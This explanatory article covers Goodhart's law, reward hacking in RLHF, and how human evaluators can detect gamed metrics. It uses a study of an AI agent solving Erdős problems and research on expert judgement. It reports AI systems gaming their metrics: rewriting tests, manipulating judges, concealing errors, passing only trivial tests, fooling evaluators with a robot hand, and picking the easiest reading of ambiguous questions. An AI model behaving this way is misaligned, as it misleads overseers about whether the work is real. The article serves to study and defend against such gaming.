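# Can trained human judgement detect when a metric diverges from its intended goal?

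## What it means for a metric to diverge from its goal

A metric is a measurement that stands in for a goal. Schools use test scores to measure learning, software teams run tests to find out whether a program works, and AI companies train models on scores meant to track how helpful an answer is. Such substitutes are hard to avoid because the goal itself is usually slow or expensive to measure, and sometimes impossible. But people and machines working to raise a metric sometimes find ways to do so that don't help the goal, or that damage it. A common safeguard is to ask experts to judge whether the work does what its sponsors wanted.

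A metric diverges from its goal when a solution does well on the metric but fails the goal. For example, a teacher sets twenty algebra problems because she wants her pupils to learn algebra. Learning is the goal, and the number of right answers is the metric. A pupil who copies twenty right answers from a classmate gets full marks but learns no algebra. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the case of copied homework to introduce the same problem in AI. The pupil here is the optimising system, which means whatever searches for work that scores well; a firm or an AI model in training can fill the same role. The teacher acts as an evaluator when she reads the page and asks whether the pupil has learned anything.

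A metric can diverge from its goal without anyone cheating. If a pupil honestly memorises the steps for the twenty problems on a test but could not solve a twenty-first, the score overstates the pupil's ability. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) also concludes from theoretical work on AI that the gap grows as the optimiser pushes harder, and that it is a property of the metric, whatever the optimiser intends. An evaluator who looks only for signs of dishonesty will therefore miss some important cases.

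### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem began as a joke about monetary policy. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped show that the amount of money people held in Britain had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, since it implied that interest rates alone could keep the money supply steady. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than the relationship predicted. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. He put much of the blame on the new regime, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was nearly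 always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Charles Goodhart introduced what is now called Goodhart's law in a "jocular footnote", as he described it, for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper as the first to mention the law. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit it to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

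Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a related law in the same decade. In his view, when a society leans heavily on a number to make decisions, people come under pressure to manipulate that number, and its use starts to damage the social processes that it was supposed to track. This claim about damage to the processes themselves goes further than Goodhart's law. In a schools experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. As a result, the scores stopped measuring learning and the teaching got worse.

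Neither law holds everywhere. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two, and they model optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. Suppose G and ξ are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Then the expected value of the goal among the survivors keeps rising, by roughly

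Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

for each extra point of threshold. With variances of 3 and 1, three quarters of every additional point is real. The correlation between metric and goal among those survivors still shrinks towards zero, so the metric becomes useless for ranking the best cases even while optimising it does good. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form. The picture changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that it occasionally takes enormous values. Very high scores are then mostly discrepancy, and in the example they work out, where large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. In practice, as they point out, nobody has direct access to either G or ξ. It is hard to know from the scores alone which regime one is in, which is a good reason to have somebody look at the work.

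### Four variants, and what an onlooker can see

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind these failures. The mechanisms often occur together, but some are much easier than others for a person to see when examining one piece of work.

Regressional Goodhart is ordinary statistics. An imperfect metric mixes the goal with noise, so picking the top scorers also selects for noise. Height helps in basketball, but *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant on which the paper builds, gives the best player's height as only 6′3″ and guesses that a random seven-footer in their twenties would not play as well. A scout can see that one tall recruit plays badly, but the predictable shortfall appears only when somebody compares many tall recruits with what their height predicted. A reply to the post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, denies that this counts as Goodhart's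 law, while Manheim and Garrabrant consider it the most fundamental variant because it affects every inexact metric. The dispute matters little to an evaluator, since on either view there is no trick to find in an individual case.

With extremal Goodhart, a relation that held over the ordinary range fails outside it, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A single solution is often enough to reveal the divergence, because it is extreme. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of AI models trained against imperfect scores, gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the examples a scoring model learned from, it will give longer answers higher scores without limit, and training will produce answers far longer than is useful. The paper reports that this happened in other experiments. A reader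 who knows what a normal answer looks like can notice the problem in one answer.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between metric and goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades changes the metric without changing what pupils have learned. Anyone can detect this in a single case by comparing the grade with the exam paper. Coaching in exam technique is harder to detect because each paper looks like the work of a pupil who knows the subject. The effect shows up only across the class, where scores on different tests agree less closely.

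The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own aims. The standard example, which may be a legend, is the bounty that British officials in India offered for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. An official who sees only the dead snake cannot tell where it came from, but could find out by visiting the breeder. Whether an observer can notice the divergence therefore depends on how much of the process they see. For AI agents, the equivalent of the visit is reading the trajectory, the full record of what the agent did as distinct from what it submitted. *Scaling Laws* left this variant out in 2022 because its models were not powerful enough for it. That reason no longer holds, since Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list rewritten tests, manipulated judges and concealed errors among the typical patterns. Concealment matters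 especially for human review because it can remove the sign of divergence that would otherwise be visible in a single case.

### Passing, being correct and serving the goal

When a reviewer says that a solution "works", they may mean that it passes the metric, that it is technically correct (free of error when judged against the task as written), or that it serves the goal. A solution can meet any one of these standards while failing another.

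A solution can pass the tests used to score it and still be wrong. In a programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a program earned its training reward by passing the two simplest tests for a problem, although problems had 34 tests on average. Wang and colleagues note that in mathematics, a flawed scoring method can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. An expert with enough time can in principle catch such errors by checking the work itself.

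*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's request to an AI agent as a metric, because the request leaves out unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user had already rejected without recording the decision. An agent can therefore satisfy every word of the request and still defeat its purpose. Checking the result against the request again will not help, because the request never contained the missing information. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in which the designers of a simulated robot wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down, which earned the reward by raising that face without stacking the blocks.

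A strange solution can still serve the goal, though, so an evaluator who rejects whatever looks strange will reject some of the best work. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal to winning, which was the goal. They place both on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that no objective method distinguishes the good end from the bad.

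### Three layers of reward in AI training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding actions that score well. Where no formula captures what people want, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can respond to users' questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

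This puts two substitutes between the training process and the goal. Wen and colleagues give each layer a symbol:

| Layer | What it is | Why something cheaper replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| R* | The true objective, such as whether an answer is correct | Establishing it typically takes experts working without a time limit |
| R^human | Ratings by individual people, usually under time pressure | Training needs far more ratings than people can supply |
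| R^train | An automatic imitation of those ratings, such as a reward model | Nothing does; this is what training optimises |

Reward hacking here means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and say hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, except in trivial cases, every proxy allows such outputs. The proof does not show that a given system will find them, or that a person would fail to recognise them.

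Researchers can directly measure the gap between a metric and its goal when they build a task with known answers. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this with a multiple-choice quiz. The true reward always goes to the correct answer, but on questions with a hint, the proxy reward goes to the hinted answer, so the two rewards differ whenever the hint is misleading.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied the gap between ratings and their imitation on a larger scale. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human raters, a second reward model learned to imitate it, and the experimenters optimised a language model against the imitation. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose in proportion to the square root of the language model's distance from its starting point, and then declined.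 (The distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs.) If well-behaved regressional noise were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the decline mainly to the extremal variant. Lambert adds that this differs from overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it has seen and badly on new ones. Here the model's score improves on new examples too, but the measure used to score it was slightly wrong from the start.

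That experiment contains no people, so it cannot measure the gap between human ratings and what people really want. The paper acknowledges this and mentions raters who choose an option that only appears to match their intent. In one early trial, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator.

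The robot hand shows how human judgement can be both a check on a metric and a metric itself. Developers turned to people because recognising a good outcome is often easier than specifying it, and a person who inspects finished work can catch what a formula missed. But once approval determines the reward, the system is optimised for approval, and verdicts that used to be independent evidence become less accurate, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Even the answers used to check those verdicts may come from human judgement. For the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, while the evaluators in the experiment had three minutes each. The groups had more people and more time, and no model had been trained against their judgements.

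### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can accept a faulty solution or reject a sound one. The table uses an invented example of 100 solutions, 20 of which are faulty.

| | Solution serves the goal (80) | Solution fails the goal (20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | Correct acceptance: 72 | False approval: 5 |
| **Evaluator rejects or flags** | False alarm: 8 | Correct rejection: 15 |

The false approval rate is the share of faulty solutions that the evaluator accepts, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that the evaluator rejects or flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Neither rate can replace the other, because an evaluator who accepts everything has no false alarms but a false approval rate of 100%. Further measures are needed to assess how well an evaluator distinguishes faulty solutions from sound ones, and how far to trust a single acceptance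 when faults are rare.

Research papers often report these errors as "false positives", but the term can have opposite meanings. Wen and colleagues treat "this output is correct" as the positive verdict, so their human false positive rate is the false approval rate. Work on automatic monitors usually treats "this is a hack" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* follows that convention when it reports a monitor's recall, the share of hacks that the monitor catches. A recall of 90% corresponds to a false approval rate of 10%. Readers need to check what each paper counts as a positive before comparing figures.

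## Stating the goal so that a divergence can be seen

Neither error rate is meaningful until somebody decides what counts as a faulty solution. The metric cannot be used to decide this, because a divergent solution passes it. The people who want the work done therefore begin a review by writing down what the metric leaves out.

People who set a metric can make its divergence from the goal easier to see in three steps. First, they state the goal in words that do not mention the metric. Second, before any solutions arrive, they list examples that would pass the metric but be worthless. Third, they ask each evaluator to judge separately whether a solution is correct and whether it serves the goal. The evidence for these steps comes mainly from failures where people skipped them, not from a controlled trial.

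A problem in number theory shows why the list is useful. Paul Erdős asked how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers for which a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number. It is easy to find a worthless answer. If a equals n, the two expressions are identical whatever b is, so a = n = 10 and b = 1,000 gives a gap of 1,000. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives one way to exclude such answers, by requiring a and b both to stay below n by some fixed fraction of n. This condition is easy to write once somebody has thought of the answers it needs to exclude.

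Good places to look for entries are values at the edge of the permitted range, loose readings of technical terms, conditions that every specialist takes for granted, and previously published answers. The two verdicts matter because an evaluator who only has to say whether the proof is correct must accept a = n, since that proof is correct.

### Seven hundred open problems

A Google DeepMind study of Erdős's problems shows how much the second verdict can matter. The problems came from a public list that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Erdős sometimes worded his questions ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. The list therefore already contained one person's judgements about what Erdős meant.

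Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the list then gave as open. In the terms used so far, the goal was an answer to the question Erdős meant to ask, and the metric was a valid proof of the statement as listed. The grading went from cheap judges to expensive ones:

1. **The agent itself, 2–9 December 2025.** One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. This left 212 responses that looked potentially correct.
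2. **Mathematicians from the team, until about 21 December.** Most were not specialists in the relevant field. They worked quickly and accepted that their judgements would be noisier, and they cut the pool to 27.
3. **The team's own specialists.** They vetted the 27 carefully, and asked outside experts for help when a proof was correct but might not be new.
4. **A final investigation.** The team searched for earlier solutions and checked whether each answer addressed the intended problem. They then circulated the results privately among outside experts before publishing them.

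The graders marked 12 of the 212 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended.

| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who checked only the mathematics and never made a mistake would have accepted 63 solutions, 50 of which (79%) failed the goal. Her false approval rate, measured against all 187 solutions that failed the goal, would have been about 27%, and more skill at checking proofs would not have lowered it.

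The quick human stage seems to have caught many of these cases. Only 27 solutions passed it, but the final tally includes 63 technically correct ones, so at least 36 of those must have been filtered out at that stage. Presumably many of the misreadings were obvious even to mathematicians from other fields.

Whether even the 13 successes count as successes depends on what the sponsor wanted. Nine of the problems already had solutions in the literature. Finding those solutions helps someone who maintains a list of open problems, but not someone who wants to know whether an AI system can discover new mathematics. The other four solutions appeared to be new, but the team's experts thought that none of them amounted to a research paper on its own. The stated goal should specify in advance whether novelty and importance count.

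These figures are evidence about judging solutions, but a poor guide to what AI can prove today. The companion paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) calls the November 2025 model behind these figures substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

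### Why the intent was slower to settle than the proofs

Feng and colleagues were surprised that the final investigation was the longest and most arduous part of the work. It involved both searching the literature and working out what Erdős meant. They name the literature search as the hardest step for their experts but do not time the two tasks separately, so the study does not show how long working out his intent would have taken alone. The tasks are also hard to separate, because the old papers that might contain a solution are the best record of what Erdős meant.

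A reader can check a proof by following its steps, but the evidence of what the problem's author intended is outside the proof. For Erdős, that evidence is spread over more than 1,500 papers. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe his problems as scattered across many disorganised sources. Their search found a misprint in the statement of problem 1041.

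Most of the misreadings came from conventions. Bloom's site explains how it uses technical terms, but the team had not given Aletheia those explanations. For example, "convolution" can mean either of two standard ways to combine sequences f and g. Additive convolution computes the new value at 6 from terms whose indices add up to 6, such as f(2)g(4), while Dirichlet convolution uses terms whose indices multiply to 6, such as f(2)g(3). A proof about the wrong kind can be flawless, so a checker who doesn't know which kind the question meant will find nothing wrong with it. Less often, the listed statement itself was wrong because Bloom's site or Erdős had miscopied or omitted something, which made the problem too easy.

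In the companion paper, Feng and colleagues report that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even when a human expert would have seen at once that nobody intended it. They connect this with specification gaming, the problem that Krakovna and colleagues illustrated with copied homework. Vague wording is therefore a bigger problem for the task writer than it would be with a careful human solver, who may ask what an unclear question means or pick the more interesting reading.

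An unexpectedly easy answer is better treated as a reason to reread the question than as grounds for rejecting the answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recounts how Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker version of Erdős-124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the error until the trivial proof appeared. But some old problems really are easy. Feng and colleagues think the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Erdős-1089, though its authors apparently didn't know Erdős had asked the question. Erdős-397 is nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 exam for choosing China's olympiad team. An evaluator who rejected every easy solution would have lost both.

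### Erdős-75

In one case, Erdős-75, the listed wording was an accurate copy and the answer was not suspiciously easy. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An independent set is a group of points with no lines between them. As listed, the problem was to find a graph that has chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity larger than that of the whole numbers, but whose finite pieces contain large independent sets. For every ε > 0, each piece with n points must contain an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points, provided n is large enough.

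Aletheia found such a graph with the help of a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The theorem supplies graphs that need ℵ₁ colours overall, but in which any finite piece that needs many colours must be enormous. Aletheia chose the rate of growth so that a piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. The most common colour in the piece then covers at least

n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3)

points. No line joins any two of them, so they form an independent set, and for large n this number exceeds n^(1−ε). The proof is correct and the problem it solves is not trivial.

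After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues learned that the listed wording was still not the intended problem. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 survey of Erdős's favourite problems, in which Erdős had misstated his own question. He had left out a condition on the size of the graph. The team gives the correction for a stronger form of the question, which asks for independent sets whose size is proportional to n. The corrected version requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colours must have at least that many points, but it is easier to build if it can have far more. Another internal model had answered the stronger form, but its construction, after the team repaired an invalid step, uses 2^ℵ₁ points, which is more than the corrected question allows.

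The experts became suspicious because they knew the field, and older papers supported them. Erdős had stated the question properly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and again in a 1995 paper. The 1982 paper also contains essentially the same argument that the other model produced. That is a further clue to the intent, since the three mathematicians would have had little reason to pose a question that an argument in the same paper already answered.

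A formal proof could not have settled the matter. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, which here would have been the one from Bloom's list. Lean would have correctly accepted a valid proof of that statement, even though the statement omitted a condition. Feng and colleagues conclude that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof addresses the intended meaning, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, makes the same point about encoded or weakened statements.

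### Flawed solutions and flawed statements

The two verdicts are useful partly because they tell the sponsor what to repair.

| What went wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The argument contains an error | The invalid step in the answer to the stronger form of Erdős-75 | Correct the argument or reject the solution |
| The solver misread a sound statement | Additive convolution where the question meant Dirichlet convolution | Write the convention into the task and try again |
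| The statement omits or distorts something | Erdős-75 without a limit on the number of points | Correct the statement and re-examine every solution to the old one |

When the DeepMind group tested Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026, the grades included "Misinterpreted" as well as "Critically Flawed" and "Inadequate". A single failing grade would have hidden these differences. Feng and colleagues report that two runs attempted problem 5, and that experts graded one answer correct and the other misinterpreted. This suggests that what needs fixing is how Aletheia reads the question.

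Unwritten conventions can also produce false alarms. Specialists assume that the semisimple Lie groups in FirstProof's problem 7 are linear, though such groups need not be. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that an AI checker without this information can easily report a nonexistent flaw. The researchers explicitly added the condition before testing whether their checker could find the real error in a faulty proof. A human evaluator from a neighbouring field could make the same mistake, so evaluators need the conventions in writing as much as solvers do.

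### Whether reviewers invent the intent afterwards

Someone whose solution was rejected may object that the reviewers chose the goal after seeing the answer. The objection has some force, because Erdős died in 1996 and nobody can ask him what he meant. Feng and colleagues write of "what we deemed to be the intended interpretation". If reviewers can settle the intent however they like, they can reject any solution they dislike, or accept a weak one by reading the question generously.

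The objection is hardest to dismiss for Erdős-728, the problem about factorials. Sothanaphan gives the sequence of events. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof obtained with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. The site's statement of the problem was vague at the time, and it was unclear which version Erdős had meant. Participants on the site's forum agreed that the proof was only a partial result and identified the version they would regard as the problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of it. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved in its spirit, "as reconstructed by" the site's community.

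The forum settled on the goal after seeing the first proof, so the objection is fair for that proof. It does not apply to the second, because the chosen version was public before the AI systems proved it. It is still doubtful whether Erdős would have recognised that version as his own.

The objection is much weaker when the evidence for the intent existed before the solution, as it did for Erdős-75. The papers used to decide that case are decades older than the solution, and a mathematician who had never heard of Aletheia could have compared them and reached the same reading. The same is true where Bloom's site had already defined a term. The reviewers were also a company's researchers judging their own agent. They had good reason to want a high count, yet they ruled that 50 of its 63 technically correct solutions did not answer the intended question.

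Deciding whether a solution is correct also takes judgement. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős-1051 accepted it. The fifth did not, because one step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. They still disagreed after debating it, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from a different run.

Several practices leave reviewers less room to invent a problem's intended meaning. Written conventions fix the meaning of terms before anyone attempts the task. Outside experts bring knowledge that the original team lacks, as they did with Erdős-75. The group promised revised statements for the 50 problems whose solutions did not address the intended problem. A revised statement lets other mathematicians dispute the reviewers' reading and gives the next solver a fixed target.

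Fixing the statement before there is anything to judge is better still. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public repository of mathematical statements that people write in Lean and vet in advance. Mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Formal proofs confirmed both against statements already in the repository, so nobody could complain that the statements had been changed to fit the results. Where no such statement exists and neither old papers nor experts can settle the meaning, reviewers can still record the case as ambiguous, as the DeepMind graders did with 12 responses.

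## Choosing and training the evaluators

Someone still has to judge whether a solution meets the written goal. People with long experience and a good reputation in the field are often the right choice. But experienced people judge much better than beginners in some occupations and hardly better in others, and the difference depends on the task as much as on the people. A sponsor should therefore ask whether the task allows skilled judgement before looking for skilled evaluators.

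### Where expert judgement can exist

The best-known answer comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. In an Israeli army research unit in the 1950s, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each candidate. Klein studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. This generally worked well.

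Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, follow Herbert Simon in treating skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory that gives the expert the answer. This can work only if the environment offers valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what she wants to know. She must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

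An evaluator need not be able to name the cues she uses. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular incidents uncovered a range of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

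Larrick and Feiler (2015) reach much the same view in their research review, *Expertise in Decision Making*. The table draws on both works.

| Judgement | Valid cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Strong | Clear, over thousands of games |
| Sensing that a newborn has an infection | Fairly strong | Test results soon follow |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Strong | Clear, within a day |
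| Making a psychological diagnosis | Weak | The psychologist may never learn whether it was right |
| Predicting a share's future price | Practically none | Plentiful, but mostly luck |
| Forecasting politics years ahead | Practically none | Late and ambiguous |

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which made his hunches appear correct. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked".

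An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her judgement meets the conditions. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception, as it rained on 90% of the occasions when they gave a 90% chance of rain.

### Experts and simple rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman and Klein also cite a later analysis of 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 and people in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

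Much of the formulas' advantage is consistency. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out statistically how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new patients. Judgements made with these weights were almost always more accurate than the clinician's own. The weights contained only the clinician's knowledge, so the clinician had probably applied that knowledge inconsistently.

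Kahneman and Klein do not conclude from these studies that experts are inept. Most of the tasks had weak, noisy cues, and the studies produced no clear example of clinicians missing a strong cue that a formula used. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, similarly argues that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts largely because they studied different kinds of work. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, mathematicians and accountants, among others, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to do well where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and what they were judging did not keep changing.

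Auditors were on both lists. Shanteau told Kahneman and Klein that auditors who are expert with hard data, such as the money customers owe a firm, may be much worse with soft data, such as signs of fraud. This is similar to the problem of a gamed metric, because a company's accounts are a metric of its financial health, and an auditor who is good at checking the figures may not notice that somebody has arranged them to mislead.

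A review for divergence rarely meets all the requirements for replacing evaluators with a formula, even though these findings might seem to favour doing so. According to Kahneman and Klein, a formula needs a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. If a reliable and affordable measure of the goal existed, the sponsor could have used it as the metric, and any fixed formula gives the optimising system something new to exploit. Reviewers can still make their judgements more consistent, as a formula would, for example by answering the same written questions about every solution.

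### What this means for gamed metrics

Some divergences leave strong cues. A programmer can learn to recognise when an AI agent has rewritten a test instead of repairing the program, and a number theorist who knows which kind of convolution is intended on Bloom's site can see when a proof uses the other kind. Other divergences leave no cue in the individual solution. For example, an examiner will not learn to spot coached pupils by marking single papers, however many she marks.

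Good feedback is harder to find than good cues. An evaluator who accepts a faulty solution learns of her mistake only if the fault later causes trouble and somebody traces it to her verdict. If she rejects a sound solution, she will probably never find out. Larrick and Feiler describe the same gap in hiring, where managers see how their hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed.

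One-sided feedback can be worse than too little feedback. Larrick and Feiler also describe shop managers who find out how much stock they failed to sell, but not how much more they could have sold when the shelves were empty. Over time, people in this position underestimate demand, even if they know the principles of stock management and are rewarded for accuracy. Similarly, if an evaluator hears complaints about sound work she delayed but never about faulty work she let through, she will probably come to accept too much.

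The metric itself is a particularly bad source of feedback. Suppose a company tells its reviewers that they were right whenever a program they approved later passes the tests. The reviewers will learn to predict the tests, including the tests' mistakes, and they will seem to be getting more skilled as they agree with the metric more often.

Cues also stay valid only while the optimising system stays the same. A chess player can use a pattern for life because the rules do not change, but a new version of an AI model may fail in new ways. Training a model to win evaluators' approval also tends to remove the cues they depend on.

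A sponsor can partly avoid these problems by choosing the question carefully. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company's shares are worth today, but not how the price will change. Similarly, an evaluator can practise on "Does this proof use the definition on Bloom's site?" and get clear answers. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone reliable at judging "Would Erdős have been satisfied?", because that question doesn't give clear answers to learn from.

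### Whom to choose

Larrick and Feiler define an expert as someone who repeatedly performs better than others. They warn against relying on credentials or impressive reasoning, since an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently without predicting anything. They also find that expertise seldom transfers between fields. A brilliant chess player, for example, has no special ability to spot fraud. This suggests choosing evaluators from the relevant field and testing them on cases with known answers.

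Evaluators usually need long experience, but experience alone is not enough. People stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, so a reviewer who has approved thousands of routine solutions may have learned little about unusual ones. Experts seem to have an advantage on problems that are neither routine nor extremely vague. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* reports an experiment with such a problem, in which experts selected fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices and made more accurate judgements.

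Expertise also affects how much weight a first impression deserves. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) reports two studies in which intuition was more effective relative to analysis when people knew the domain well. An experienced evaluator's unease about a solution is therefore a good reason to look further, even if she cannot yet say what is wrong. A beginner's unease is weaker evidence, so it makes more sense to have her work through the solution step by step.

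### How people learn to judge quality

Education researchers call the skill evaluative judgement. Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018), in *Developing evaluative judgement*, define it as the "capability to make decisions about the quality of work of oneself and others". It requires a sense of what good work is and the ability to apply that sense to a particular piece. Someone checking whether a metric has been gamed needs to understand the goal well enough to tell whether a solution she has never seen before meets it.

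Much of the theory comes from Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher. *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (Sadler, 1989) deals mainly with work that people judge on several criteria at once, and Sadler considers his account less relevant where answers are simply right or wrong. It is therefore more useful for judging whether a solution serves the goal than whether it is technically correct. In his view, experts combine overlapping criteria into one overall impression without following a formal rule, and their standards are largely tacit, so they cannot teach them just by writing a list. A list for essays may include coherence, but a learner who has never compared coherent and incoherent essays will not know what to look for.

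Tai and colleagues recommend five existing teaching practices, with some refinements. All five could be adapted for evaluators:

- **Exemplars** are pieces of work of varying quality for learners to study. The University of Surrey's *Developing Students' Evaluative Judgement*, a guide for teachers, suggests that groups grade them against the criteria, or that teachers record themselves marking a poor, an average and a good report. A sponsor could record an expert reviewing a gamed solution in the same way.
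- **Rubrics** describe what work looks like at each level of quality. The Surrey guide recommends that students help turn general descriptions into criteria for the specific assignment, because they understand the criteria better if they took part in writing them.
- **Self-assessment** asks learners to judge their own work before a teacher does. In the Surrey version, the teacher's feedback then responds to the student's self-assessment as well as to the work, which lets the student see where her judgement was off.
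- **Peer review** gives learners practice on work by others at their level. It works best on aspects that peers know enough to comment on.
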